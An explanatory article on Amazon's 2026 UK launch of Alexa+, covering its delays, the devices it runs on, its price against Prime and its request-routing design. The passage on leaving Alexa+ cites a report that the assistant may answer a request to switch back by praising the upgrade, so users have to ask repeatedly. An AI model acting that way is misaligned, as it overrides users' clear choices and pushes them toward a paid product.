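# Alexa+ in the UK: Amazon's 2026 launch of its generative AI assistant

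## Alexa before the launch, and what Amazon launched on 19 March 2026

Alexa+ is Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, rebuilt on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Amazon launched it in the United Kingdom on 19 March 2026, the first European country to get it. The launch began with Early Access, a free period before full release. People who bought an eligible new device got Alexa+ immediately, while those who already owned one could register for an invitation. In its UK launch statement, Amazon said it planned to invite hundreds of thousands of people within weeks. After Early Access ends, Alexa+ will cost £19.99 a month, with no extra charge for members of Prime, Amazon's delivery and video subscription.

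Amazon released Alexa in 2014 with the Echo, a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. Echo is now a range of smart speakers, and the models with a screen are called Echo Show. A large language model (LLM) is a model that has learned from large amounts of text and produces language piece by piece. For Echo owners, the change in March 2026 was mostly in the software. They could now hold a conversation over several turns, turn on the lights by saying "It's dark", or book a table through the reservation service OpenTable. Some of the features Amazon described that day were still to come, including use through a web browser and links to Just Eat.

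### How the original Alexa worked

Before Alexa+, Alexa handled a request in four steps. First, a small program on the Echo checked the sound from the microphones for the wake word, usually "Alexa", and began sending speech to Amazon's servers when it detected one. There, a speech recogniser converted the audio into text. Another program then compared the text with a list of request types, which developers call intents, that Amazon's engineers or outside developers had defined in advance. "Set a timer for ten minutes" matched the intent for starting a timer, and "ten minutes" supplied its length. Finally, Alexa ran the code attached to that intent and spoke a scripted reply with the details filled in.

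In *How Amazon blew Alexa’s shot to dominate AI*, an investigation for the business magazine Fortune, Goldman (2024) described Alexa as a collection of small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules. Del Rey (2024) reported in *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*, also for Fortune, that Amazon wrote Alexa's replies in advance and revised them over time.

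This design suited short commands, such as setting a timer, because people phrase them in a limited number of ways and the result was the same every time Alexa matched the text to the right intent. It handled requests that the engineers had not foreseen badly. Alexa could act on "Turn on the lights" but probably not on "I can't see a thing in here", because somebody would have had to write a rule connecting that complaint to the lamp. Outside companies could add functions through Skills, roughly Alexa's equivalent of phone apps. There were about 100,000 Skills by 2024, but users often had to remember both a Skill's name and the phrase that opened it.

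So people adjusted their speech to suit Alexa. A former Amazon scientist told Goldman that customers were "talking in Alexa language". In the BBC's *Currys boss*, a July 2023 news report, Joseph Teasdale of the research firm Enders Analysis made the same complaint about smart speakers in general: "If you don't word your request just right, they don't understand you". Many owners settled on a few requests they knew would work. By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most of them were using Alexa as a kitchen timer and trivia machine, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the Alexa+ announcement.

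An LLM largely removes the need for exact wording. It can connect "I can't see, turn it all on" with the lights without a rule written for that phrase. But it is less predictable. The original Alexa chose from a fixed list of actions that engineers had already tested, whereas an LLM has to compose the right instruction for each device or service and can get it wrong. A researcher who was an intern on the Alexa team in the first months after ChatGPT's release told Goldman that nobody had yet shown at that time that an LLM could switch on the lights from a remark like that. Work on this problem took up much of the next three years.

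### From the 2023 preview to the US release

Amazon first showed a generative Alexa in September 2023, at an event near Washington. David Limp, then its head of devices, began by saying "Alexa, let's chat". He asked how his favourite American football team was doing and had Alexa write a message reminding his friends to watch the next game. In its post on the preview, Amazon promised an LLM custom-built for voice and connected to hundreds of thousands of devices and services through APIs, which are fixed ways for one program to send requests to another. A parent would be able to use a single sentence to set up a nightly routine that announced bedtime to the children, dimmed the lights upstairs, turned on the porch light and started the bedroom fan. Amazon acknowledged in the same post that calling APIs reliably had been an unsolved problem for LLMs, but told US customers to expect a free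 preview "soon". Fortune later reported that Amazon's internal target for a test version was early 2024.

Amazon missed that target. Goldman interviewed more than a dozen former employees to find out why, and several of their explanations stem from how the original Alexa worked. Over the years, Amazon had collected a huge number of short commands but very little conversation, so the team had to generate artificial dialogues for training. A former research scientist on the project said the model was trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024. For fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks, he said Amazon had about 1 million examples, compared with Meta's 10 million.

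The division's structure made matters worse because Alexa's staff worked in large separate groups for the home, music, shopping and so on, and each group wanted to fine-tune the shared model for its own requests. If the home group trained it on lights and thermostats and the music group then trained it on songs, the model became worse at lights and thermostats, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One scientist in the home group said that finding a setting that served all twelve areas was "almost a lottery".

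The new Alexa had to do everything the old one did, on thousands of kinds of device, while also holding a conversation. A former smart home manager said that even the best models of mid-2024 had difficulty turning spoken dialogue into a correct API call. Another manager had concluded that Amazon would need to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, but his superiors did not want to consider it. According to a former employee, the version in the demonstration did not meet Amazon's own criteria for release.

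Goldman's sources also blamed a shortage of the newest chips and Amazon's preference for its profitable cloud business over Alexa, which reportedly lost billions of dollars a year. Amazon rejected much of this. A spokeswoman called the scientists' details "dated", said the company had access to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and denied that Alexa had lost out to other projects. On chips and priorities, it is Amazon's word against that of anonymous former employees, many of whom had left within the previous six months and some of whom had lost their jobs there.

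Del Rey's evidence is firmer because it comes from internal Amazon papers written between August and early November 2024. Employees wrote that latency, the delay between a request and the response, "remains a critical issue requiring significant improvements". People who tried the new Alexa rated their satisfaction at 4.57 out of 7, below the target of 5.5. The papers mention at least three dates in 2024 for a public announcement, the last of them 14 November, and Amazon missed them all. According to the papers, about 3.8 million people, nearly a tenth of those who actively used Alexa through an Echo, had devices that could not run the new version. Only a little over 300 Skills would be ready at launch.

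Del Rey cautioned that the papers were a snapshot and that Amazon might already have fixed some of the faults. The papers contain little about chips or company politics, but they support the former employees' central claim that the product was not ready a year after the demonstration. Amazon's own account was fairly similar. Its spokeswoman told Del Rey that the company could not simply put a new model on top of the old service, and that it was hard to get LLMs to carry out actions accurately and without making things up.

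Amazon announced the new assistant, under the name Alexa+, at an event in New York on 26 February 2025. Amazon (2025) set the US price at $19.99 a month, or free with Prime, and said there were more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide. TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa event as it happened* (2025) reported that the release would begin "in the coming weeks" with households that owned one of four Echo Show models. The release had begun by 2 April, when the research firm EMARKETER published an article, listed in its *Alexa Trends & Statistics*, on features that Amazon had promised but not yet delivered.

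Amazon gave people access to Alexa+ gradually. In July 2025 the company said it had millions of users (Fortune, 2025). Amazon released Alexa+ fully in the US on 4 February 2026, nearly two and a half years after Limp's demonstration, and said tens of millions of people had joined Early Access by then (Amazon, 2026). Alexa+ reached British customers six weeks later.

### The order of the country launches

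Amazon (2026) keeps a list of launch dates, which it last updated on 28 October 2026, the day before the service opened in Japan. The table follows that list, with the US added from the sources above.

| Country | Early Access began | Full release, as of 28 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Spring 2025 | 4 February 2026 |
| Canada | 20 November 2025 | 11 June 2026 |
| Mexico | 22 January 2026 | Not yet |
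| **United Kingdom** | **19 March 2026** | **Not yet** |
| Italy | 15 April 2026 | Not yet |
| Spain | 23 April 2026 | Not yet |
| Germany and Austria | 7 May 2026 | Not yet |
| France | 26 May 2026 | Not yet |
| Brazil | 18 June 2026 | Not yet |
| Australia | 6 August 2026 | Not yet |
| India | 16 September 2026 | Not yet |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 | Not yet |

The UK was the fourth country to get Alexa+ and the first outside North America. Italy followed within four weeks, and by the end of May the service was open in five more European countries. The free Early Access period has lasted longer in the UK than in Canada, which moved to full release after a little under seven months. The UK had passed that mark by late October and was still in Early Access, as was Mexico, which started two months before the UK. Amazon plans to add more than ten further countries in 2027.

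Some trade reports give other dates. Expert Reviews' *Alexa+ arrives in the UK* (2026), for example, dates the start of the British service to 18 March and the launch of Alexa+ itself to "last autumn". The 18 March date may come from Amazon's list of countries, which was first published that day. American customers had already been using Alexa+ for months by the autumn of 2025.

### The size of Alexa's UK base

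Amazon had a large British audience to move to the new service. It says UK customers interacted with Alexa 114 billion times in the three years before the launch, or about 104 million times a day. For Japan, which has far more people, it reports nearly 30 billion interactions over three years. Amazon also counts 56 million smart home devices connected to Alexa in the UK, but these are devices that Alexa controls, such as bulbs, plugs and thermostats, so the figure doesn't measure how many homes have an Echo. The interaction count doesn't measure how many people use Alexa either. The closest figure for that is from July 2023, when Amazon told the BBC that more than eight million people in the UK used Alexa every day and that the number of UK customers using it had grown by 15% in the previous year.

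All of those figures come from the company. Independent surveys instead measure ownership of smart speakers of any brand. *Media Nations 2026 UK report* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, uses data from RAJAR, which measures British radio audiences. About 49% of adults told RAJAR in 2025/26 that they owned a voice-activated speaker. The share rose from 38% in 2021/22 to 46% a year later, and hardly changed in the latest year. Since this includes Google's and Apple's speakers, the proportion of adults with an Echo must be lower. Ownership also overstates use, since only 68% of owners said they listened to any audio on the device, whether radio, music, podcasts or audiobooks.

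Other counts are also consistent with fast growth that has since levelled off. The share of households with a smart speaker rose during the pandemic from 22% in 2020 to 39%, according to Ofcom figures cited in the law firm Wiggin's *Ofcom publishes research exploring usage of and attitudes towards smart speakers*. In July 2023, 52% of British adults told the market research company Kantar that they had a smart speaker at home. Powell's *Smart speaker trends* compares Kantar's British figure with 40% in Germany, 23% in Spain and 18% in France.

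Those ownership figures made Britain the obvious place to start in Europe, and Amazon already had an English-language product to adapt. But ownership cannot fully explain the order of the launches, since Spain got Alexa+ two weeks before Germany.

Amazon lacked sales growth. In the BBC report, Alex Baldock, managing director of the electrical retailer Currys, said that smart speaker sales had "fallen off a cliff" and that people were less interested in Alexa than they used to be. Amazon replied that Currys accounted for very few of its high-street sales. One retailer's experience in a year of squeezed household budgets is weak evidence about Alexa, but Kantar's survey also suggests a flat market. Only 1.4% of British adults, about 744,000 people, meant to buy a smart speaker in the following twelve months, a share that had barely changed in years. Teasdale attributed this to speaker owners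 seldom replacing their device and at most buying a second one for the kitchen. In May 2026 the research firm TechInsights forecast in *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) that worldwide shipments of smart speakers and displays would fall by 6% that year, citing slow innovation and long replacement cycles among the reasons.

Amazon had not found another way to earn much from the speakers already in people's homes either. Fortune called voice shopping "largely a dud", and other sources of income fell short of the company's hopes. Executives curbed hiring in the Alexa division and then laid off thousands of workers across it, though it is unclear how many of those jobs were in the UK. Alexa+ gave Amazon a monthly subscription to sell in a country where half of adults already own a smart speaker, and gave Prime members another reason to keep paying. It also gave people a reason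 to buy a new Echo, which in March 2026 was the quickest way past the waiting list.

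## Who can use Alexa+ in the UK and what it costs

As of 28 October 2026, more than seven months after the launch, people in the UK could still join Early Access only by buying an eligible new Echo or registering an existing device online, according to Amazon. Registering is free. In Japan, buying a new Fire TV, Amazon's TV streaming device, also gives access, but in the UK the new device has to be an Echo.

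Existing Echo owners can say "Alexa, upgrade!" instead of filling in the online form, according to *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*, an Amazon help page for British customers. Amazon sends a notification to their phone once they have signed up. At launch, it didn't say how long people would wait for an invitation.

In the US, Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements* restricts the service to personal accounts, so the owner of an Echo registered to a business has to reset it and set it up again with a personal account. The account must also be set to a supported country and the device to a supported language. The same limits probably apply in the UK.

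### Which devices work

Amazon designed four recent models for Alexa+: the Echo Show 8, Echo Show 11, Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio. They have faster processors and more memory than earlier models, and can do more of the computing on the device. But Alexa+ also runs on much older hardware.

This was not obvious in March 2026. Hamilton wrote in TechRadar's *How to get early access to Alexa+ in the UK* that the site had been told to expect only those four models at first, though Amazon's UK shop suggested that every current Echo speaker would work. On launch day, Expert Reviews listed far more models, going back to the second-generation Echo Dot. GB News' *How to get Alexa+* said Amazon was starting with newer devices and would add most of the others gradually, which fits both accounts.

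The table combines the Expert Reviews list with the exclusions in Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices*, a UK help page.

| Device | Can run Alexa+ | Cannot run Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 3rd generation and later | 1st and 2nd generation |
| Echo Dot | 2nd generation and later | 1st generation |
| Echo Show | 3rd generation and later | 1st and 2nd generation |
| Echo Spot | Later models | 1st generation |
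| Fire TV | Most models | Those running Fire OS 5 |
| Fire tablets | Newer models | Fire 7, and those running Fire OS 5, 6 or 7 |

Published lists of the devices that won't work with Alexa+ differ. Amazon's help page includes the second-generation Echo, but GB News did not. GB News also named the first-generation Echo Plus, which is missing from Amazon's page, so owners of that model should check before they register. The older Echo Dots seem to work. One user reported in *Alexa+ rollout starting in UK*, a discussion on the SmartThings smart home forum, that Alexa+ was running on "5 elderly Echo Dots" and a fourth-generation Echo, with every command and routine working as before.

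Few Alexa devices are too old to run Alexa+. Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice president for Alexa and Echo, said in January 2026 that 97% of all the devices the company had ever shipped worldwide could support it, Stuff reported. In 2024, Del Rey reported that nearly a tenth of active Echo users had unsuitable devices. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is a share of devices shipped and the second a share of users, and Amazon may have extended support to more models in between.

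When an owner joins Early Access, any incompatible device keeps working but stays on the original Alexa. A household can therefore have Alexa+ in the kitchen and the original in a bedroom on the same account.

### The browser version

At launch, British users could reach Alexa+ through an Echo, a compatible Fire TV or the Alexa phone app. Amazon promised a browser version "soon", and Expert Reviews expected it within a couple of weeks, but it took four months. Wilmot (2026), in *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK*, reported its arrival on 20 July for the technology magazine T3.

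Amazon opened the browser version to everyone in UK Early Access, with no separate invitation. Users type their requests and can continue a conversation they began on an Echo. They can also upload documents, emails and pictures, for instance to have Alexa+ copy the dates of a child's swimming lessons into the family calendar. Controls for lights, heating, door locks and security cameras appear beside the chat, so someone at work can see who is at the front door and let a relative in.

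It is less clear whether people without an Alexa device could use the browser version. Expert Reviews wrote in March that they would be able to try the service through a browser or the app. But Amazon opened the website only to people already in Early Access, and both routes it described in October involve a device. Its help page mentions owning an Echo only as a condition for signing up by voice, which suggests that someone with just a phone or laptop might be able to register online, though Amazon has not said so plainly.

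### Going back to the original Alexa

In the US, users can leave Alexa+ by saying "End Alexa+". According to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, the device then returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode on, which keeps it listening for a few seconds after each reply. Users can turn this mode off by voice. One member of a household can leave without ending the main account holder's subscription.

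Make Tech Easier's *Amazon’s Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members* warned American readers that Alexa might respond to a request to switch back by praising the upgrade, and that they might have to ask several times. Once the request succeeds, every device on the account switches back. Users can also type the request in the app, and the confirmation email includes a link for anyone who changes their mind.

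Both sets of instructions are for US users. British users can probably do the same, since Amazon still has to run the original Alexa in the UK for devices that cannot use Alexa+. They also have less need to, because during Early Access Alexa+ goes to people in Britain who sign up for it or buy a new Echo. Make Tech Easier was writing about US Prime members whom Amazon had upgraded without asking.

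### The price, and how it compares with Prime

Alexa+ is free for everyone in UK Early Access, whether or not they belong to Prime. Amazon has promised not to charge anyone automatically when the £19.99 monthly fee for non-members begins. Non-members who do nothing will presumably go back to the original Alexa, as US users do when their Alexa+ benefits end.

Alexa+ alone will cost £19.99 a month, or £239.88 a year. Prime, which includes it, costs £8.99 a month, or £107.88 a year. Someone who wants only Alexa+ would therefore save £132 a year by joining Prime instead. Amazon also sells annual Prime membership for £95, which raises the saving to £144.88.

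Amazon charges students and people aged 18 to 24 half price for Prime, £4.49 a month or £47.49 a year, and says its discounted memberships carry the same benefits. At the discounted annual price, a year of Prime costs less than two and a half months of Alexa+ alone. Some British mobile phone contracts also include a period of free Prime.

The UK price of Prime has not changed since September 2022, when Amazon raised it from £7.99 to £8.99 a month and from £79 to £95 a year (Fortune, 2022). Garrett (2026) listed the same prices on 4 September in *Amazon Prime deals for September 2026*, a Radio Times guide. Amazon could raise them again. In Australia, it raised the annual fee from A$79 to A$99 this year (Information Age, *Amazon hikes annual Prime membership from $79 to $99*, 2026). But the UK monthly price would have to more than double before Alexa+ alone became cheaper than Prime.

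### Why Alexa+ costs more alone than with Prime

Amazon's reasons for including Alexa+ in Prime do not explain why it charges everyone else so much. In its announcement of the full US release, Amazon (2026) called Prime the best value because it "bundles savings, convenience, and entertainment into a single membership", and said Alexa+ helps members get more out of other benefits, such as Prime Video and Amazon Music. In an article updated for the full Canadian release, Amazon (2025) presented Alexa+ as the newest Prime benefit.

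TechRadar argued in August 2026 that Amazon was probably using a free version of Alexa+ for American televisions to let people try the assistant, in the hope that they would join Prime. Amazon has not confirmed this.

The prices fit that reading. Hardly anyone who compares them will choose to pay £19.99, so Amazon is unlikely to be counting on many subscribers at that price. But the figure makes Prime look like a good deal, because members can tell themselves they are getting a £19.99 service for free.

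The cost of running the assistant is a weaker explanation for the £19.99 price. LLMs are expensive to run, and a heavy user might cost Amazon a lot. Yet Prime members in the US and Canada can use Alexa+ without limit, and in the US the membership covers the whole household. If one customer's use cost Amazon £19.99, it would lose money on every member who used the assistant that much, unless it made up the difference through shopping or by keeping people in Prime who would otherwise leave. That again suggests that the main purpose of the price is to support Prime.

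T3's *Alexa+ is finally available in the UK* called the arrangement "a compelling bonus" for people who already pay for Prime, but noted that Amazon could change it later.

### Prices and free versions in other countries

In every country in the table below, Amazon charges a monthly fee for Alexa+ without Prime and includes it in Prime membership at no extra charge. The status column is correct as of 28 October 2026.

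| Market | Monthly price without Prime | Cost over a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £19.99 | £239.88 | Free during Early Access |
| Eurozone (Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Spain) | €22.99 | €275.88 | Free during Early Access |
| Canada | C$27.99 plus tax | C$335.88 plus tax | Charging since 11 June 2026 |
| Japan | ¥3,000 | ¥36,000 | Free during Early Access from 29 October |

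The price is £19.99 in the UK and $19.99 in the US. A pound is worth more than a dollar, but British prices normally include 20% VAT while American prices leave out sales tax, so the difference before tax is smaller than the exchange rate alone would make it.

The price of Prime varies much more between countries. In the US, Alexa+ alone costs about a third more than Prime, which includes Alexa+ and costs $14.99 a month. In the UK, Alexa+ alone will cost more than twice as much as Prime. In Spain, it will cost more than four times as much if Prime is still €4.99 a month, the price set in 2022. Amazon has nevertheless set one Alexa+ price for all five eurozone countries, which suggests that it did not base the fee on the price of Prime in each country.

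Americans and Canadians without Prime can also use a text version of Alexa+ for free in a browser or the app, up to a usage limit. Amazon has announced no such version for the UK after Early Access, only the £19.99 subscription and the Prime benefit.

In August 2026, Amazon began giving Alexa+ to everyone in the US with a compatible Fire TV, with or without Prime. The upgrade is automatic. Viewers can ask for film recommendations in ordinary language, ask general questions and control home devices. They still need Prime or a subscription to use Alexa+ on an Echo, set up Routines (series of actions that run together) or use some Ring security camera features.

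The offer did not extend to Britain. Android Authority's *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free* (2026) reported on 19 August that only US users qualified, though Amazon said it might add other regions over time. Amazon's October summary of UK access did not include a free Fire TV version either. This makes little difference for now to people in Early Access, who can already use Alexa+ for free on a compatible Fire TV, but it will matter to non-members once Amazon starts charging.

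### How long the free period will last

Amazon has not said how long the free period will last, as MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Arrives in the UK, Free During Early Access* noted on the day of the launch.

By 28 October, UK Early Access had lasted 223 days and was still running. Canada's had lasted 203 days in total, while Mexico's free period had reached 279 days.

The American free period was longer than Canada's. Cord Cutters News' *Alexa+ is Now Free to Amazon Prime Members* (2026) put it at nearly a year. Counted from 2 April 2025, when the release had already begun, it lasted at least 308 days. The UK's free period would not reach 308 days until 21 January 2027, so it could continue into the new year and still be no longer than the American one.

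## How Alexa+ turns a spoken request into an action

Sai Rupanagudi, who leads Amazon's Alexa AI product team, told Alexa+ to "let me know if Daisy is not fed by noon every day". Daisy is his golden retriever, and someone comes in to feed her while he is at work. He has pointed a camera from Ring, Amazon's home security brand, at her food bowl, and he gets a notification if nobody has come by noon.

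Rupanagudi and Luu Tran, an engineer on Alexa+, used this request to explain the system in December 2025 at re:Invent, the yearly conference of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The text of their talk comes from Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript on a website for programmers. It carries a warning about errors, and Kazuya's earlier version mistakenly has the camera pointing at a football field instead of a food bowl. But both versions give the same account of how Alexa+ handles the request.

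### From speech to an expert

As on the original Alexa, a speech recogniser first converts the request into text. But the text doesn't show who Daisy is or how to check whether she has eaten. Alexa+ therefore looks up information about the household, which in this case includes a cream golden retriever and a Ring camera. It adds the relevant facts to the prompt, the text that an LLM responds to. To save time, Alexa+ starts collecting some of this information as soon as it detects the wake word.

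Next, an LLM chooses an "expert" to handle the request, a step known as routing. Amazon defines experts as groups of systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions for a specific type of task, such as playing music or setting reminders. The original Alexa had a fixed list of intents and no equivalent of this open choice.

The request about Daisy's meal could plausibly go to the notification expert, the reminder expert or the calendar expert. Tran said routing was probably the most important and difficult step, because it is very hard to recover from a wrong choice. Every later decision is about the chosen expert's tools. If the request went to the calendar expert, for example, Rupanagudi might find a daily entry at noon that said "Feed Daisy", whether or not Daisy had eaten.

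Some experts supply facts instead of carrying out actions. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, an interview from the week of the US announcement, Daniel Rausch described "information experts" that the models use to gather facts, such as news about his baseball team. Alexa+ can also route a request to another company's software. *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Yoshitake, 2025) describes a way for outside developers to connect their own specialised AI agents, and gives the music generator Suno as an example.

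### Choosing the API and filling in the details

Each expert offers several APIs. The model has to name the right one and supply its parameters, the values the API needs. For a reminder, Tran listed the time, the conditions, the frequency, the recipient and the message. The engineers did not show the actual call for Daisy, so the values in this table are illustrative.

| Parameter | Possible value | Where the value could come from |
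|---|---|---|
| Time | 12:00 in the home's time zone | "By noon" and the Echo's settings |
| Condition | The camera has not recorded Daisy eating that day | "Not fed", plus information about the dog and the camera |
| Frequency | Daily | "Every day" |
| Recipient | Rupanagudi | "Let me know" and his account |
| Message | "Daisy hasn't had her food yet" | The model writes it |

The condition is difficult to work out because Rupanagudi didn't mention a camera. Alexa+ had to infer that it could use one to check, and that "not fed" meant something visible in the footage. Once all the values are in place, the system makes the API call and confirms the request aloud. Rupanagudi said this has to happen within a couple of seconds.

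### The check at noon

At this point Alexa+ has only set up the task. Every day after that, it has to check the footage for a cream golden retriever eating before noon, and send a notification if it doesn't find one. The engineers only outlined this part, and did not say which model examines the footage or how often.

An ordinary doorbell alert starts with an event, such as somebody pressing the button, but the Daisy alert depends on something not happening, which is harder to establish from a camera. A morning without footage of Daisy eating could mean that nobody came, that the camera was offline, or that the visitor had moved the bowl. If Alexa+ looks for a dog eating rather than a person filling the bowl, Daisy could also set off a false alarm by leaving her food until one o'clock.

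AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant* gives a simpler example, an alert if the garage door is unlocked after 10 p.m. A smart lock can report whether it is locked, so Alexa+ doesn't have to interpret video.

### Why an LLM cannot simply call an API

An API accepts only certain commands in a certain format, so other software has to turn the text an LLM produces into a valid call, run it and pass back the result. In a February 2025 article on the technology behind Alexa+, Amazon wrote that LLMs "don't inherently support APIs" and that its engineers had to build a new system around the models to connect the two.

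Amazon has not published that software, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have published a smaller system that works in a similar way. *AURA* (Maben, Lakshmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source voice assistant that can search the web, send emails, look up contacts and manage a calendar. A speech recogniser converts the request into text, and an LLM then writes a response in three parts: its reasoning, the type of action it has chosen, and the information needed to carry it out, such as an email's recipient and message. A separate program, the controller, carries out the action and returns the result to the LLM, which then chooses the next action.

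AURA has only five types of action, so it doesn't need Amazon's layer of experts. Its model also writes out its reasoning every time. Amazon's engineers advised against doing this in a live service because it takes too long.

Even with such software, the model may write a call that is valid but wrong. LLMs can respond differently to the same request, and they can hallucinate things that don't exist. Rupanagudi gave the example of a model that responds to a remark about the dark by trying to turn on a light the household doesn't have. Tran described a model that makes up 67 speakers in a home with five and tries to play music on one of the imaginary ones. Such a mistake would produce a false sentence in a chat window, but in a voice assistant it can keep the music from playing.

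### How small errors add up

Alexa+ has to choose the right expert, API, parameters and parameter values. Tran said that errors compound across these steps. In a hypothetical request with four independent steps, each right 95% of the time, the chance that all four are right is about 81% (0.95⁴). If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance rises to about 96%.

Longer requests fail more often: with eight steps, the same two rates give overall success rates of about 66% and 92%. For a four-step request to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.75% of the time. An assistant that people use dozens of times a week needs to be at least that reliable, since even with a 1% failure rate they would see a failure every few days or weeks.

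In practice, the steps are not independent. For instance, background noise might make the speech recogniser mishear a word, which could lead to both the wrong expert and the wrong parameters. Alexa+ can also catch some mistakes by checking with the user. In its UK launch statement, Amazon said Alexa+ would suggest a brand of kitchen roll and ask for confirmation before ordering it. Asking every time would be tiresome for lights or music, where people expect an immediate result and a mistake does little harm.

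The tests of AURA are consistent with the idea that longer tasks fail more often. Maben and colleagues tried it on 30 tasks, the harder ones combining several goals. It completed all six easy tasks, 11 of the 12 medium ones and 10 of the 12 hard ones. This is weak evidence, because AURA failed only one more hard task than medium task, and one of the paper's co-authors did the rating.

### What Amazon's engineers learned about accuracy

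The team first put examples in the prompt, each pairing something a customer might say with the correct API call. This helped, partly because the models available then were weaker than those of late 2025. So when the engineers found a bug, they added another example. Eventually the extra examples reduced accuracy.

Tran said the prompts had become so overloaded that the model could miss the instruction that mattered, or follow an example too closely when the request called for something slightly different. Some examples also contradicted each other because the engineers had added them to fix different bugs. The engineers eventually removed many of the examples.

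Irrelevant facts about the household caused similar trouble. If someone says "turn on the lights", the model needs a list of the lights in the home, but that list makes it more likely to get a request for music wrong. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because a fix for the smart home could create a fault in music.

A model is more likely to invent speakers if the prompt doesn't list the real ones, so the prompt for a music request needs to include the speakers but not the lights. Order also matters, because the models gave more weight to instructions near the end of the prompt.

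Rewriting the APIs worked better than adding more instructions. The engineers made each API's purpose clear enough that a model could work out how to use it without examples. An API called "create reminder" then needed no line in the prompt telling the model to use it for creating reminders, and Tran said such lines lowered accuracy.

These lessons are plausible, but Tran gave no figures for accuracy before and after each change. The models were also improving during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better prompts and APIs.

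Amazon has since introduced tools that help makers of smart home devices describe their products to Alexa+ (*Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences*, 23 July 2026). According to Amazon's *Build for Alexa+*, a manufacturer can upload a product's documentation or describe its functions in ordinary language, and the tools generate most of the connection to Alexa+.

In Amazon's example, a parent says a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but the label allows only a cold wash. From the washing machine's 30 cycles, Alexa+ then picks a cold wash with enzymes, an extra rinse and a slow spin. The tools were still in preview in July, and Amazon did not say in which countries customers would be able to use features built with them.

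### Requests that need several calls

Many requests need more than one API. In February 2025, Amazon gave the example of asking Alexa+ to book lunch at a favourite restaurant and tell a friend about it. Alexa+ has to make the booking first because the text message should contain the time the restaurant confirmed.

Other calls don't depend on each other. Amazon's *Ready to meet the new Alexa?*, a list of 30 things for British customers to try, includes a single request to start the coffee, check whether the user needs an umbrella and play the news at 7.30 every morning. Starting the coffee doesn't require the weather forecast, so Alexa+ could make those two calls at the same time.

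Amazon's engineers combined some sequences of small APIs into single larger ones, mainly for speed. Making fewer calls also gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. The engineers did not explain what Alexa+ does when one call succeeds and the next fails, for example when it has booked the table but cannot send the text.

### Grounding answers in retrieved information

An LLM's knowledge is limited to its training data, which doesn't include last night's football scores or the speakers in a particular house. Amazon deals with this through grounding, in which Alexa+ retrieves relevant information from a source outside the model, such as a news service, and gives it to the model along with the question. The model then bases its answer on that information instead of its training data.

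Grounding also helps Alexa+ carry out actions. The list of five real speakers grounds a music request just as a match report grounds an answer about football. Grounding cannot guarantee a correct answer, though, because the source may be wrong or out of date, and the model may misread it.

Maben and colleagues tested a simple form of grounding by instructing AURA to search the web at least once before answering a set of multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.2%. The gain was small, but a model may be able to answer many such questions from its training alone. Searching should help more with news, which the training data doesn't cover.

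Alexa+ can also use documents that users upload. Someone can email it a PDF of a school timetable and later ask when an exam is. Putting the whole PDF into the prompt for every question would make the prompt much longer, which the engineers had been trying to avoid. Tran said a smaller model built for this purpose could answer such questions instead. The earlier of the two transcript versions contradicts this, as it has him saying that this "isn't" a suitable case for such a model, but the surrounding sentences only make sense if he said that it is.

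### Using a website when there is no API

Some companies have no API that Alexa+ can use, or have one that covers only part of what a customer might want. In February 2025, Amazon announced that Alexa+ would be able to handle these cases by using websites as a person does. In its main example, a customer with a broken oven would ask Alexa+ to get it repaired. Alexa+ would go to Thumbtack, an American website for finding tradespeople, choose someone suitable, log in, arrange the repair and tell the customer when it had finished.

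Amazon has trained a model called Nova Act to perform actions in a web browser. Software of this kind looks at a web page, chooses something to click or fill in, checks what changed and repeats until the task is complete. GeekWire reported that Amazon designed Nova Act to cope with drop-down menus, date pickers and pop-up windows, which other systems often fail to handle.

Each click is another step that can fail, so errors can add up quickly. For example, if each step were 99% reliable, a 15-step booking would succeed about 86% of the time. *Think in Context*, a set of notes on an AWS keynote from re:Invent 2025, gives Nova Act's reliability as 90% for business workflows. That is AWS's own figure and is not for Alexa+, but a home assistant that failed at one booking in ten would still need supervision.

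Amazon's first version for Alexa+ was more restricted than the oven example suggests. Yoshitake described a toolkit that companies use to define which tasks Alexa+ can do on their websites and the steps for each one. That should make the system more reliable, but it means Alexa+ can use only the sites of companies that have set this up. *Amazon alexa plus ai agent features hands on*, Techyes' review of the US service, also found that Alexa+ relied on partnerships with Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Uber and Thumbtack, and that it "can't just roam the web".

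Thumbtack's chief executive said in Yoshitake's article that his company had used Amazon's website technology to connect to Alexa+ sooner, so the method seems to have worked for at least one American service. The method's future is less clear, because Amazon's general description of Alexa+ still used the future tense for the oven repair in July 2026.

Amazon's *Alexa+ Developer Docs Home*, updated that month, lists two ways for service companies to connect, neither of which uses their websites. One is a set of ready-made designs for common tasks such as booking restaurants, ordering food and calling a taxi. The other is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to describe its tools to an AI model. Amazon now seems to prefer direct connections, though it has not said that it has dropped the website method.

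### Which of these abilities work in the UK

Most of the abilities in this section were part of the UK launch, though Amazon warns that features vary by region. The table is based on Amazon's launch material and UK help pages, which describe what Alexa+ should do, rather than on tests.

| Ability | British example | Availability in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on an indirect remark | "It's dark" turns on the lights | Since launch |
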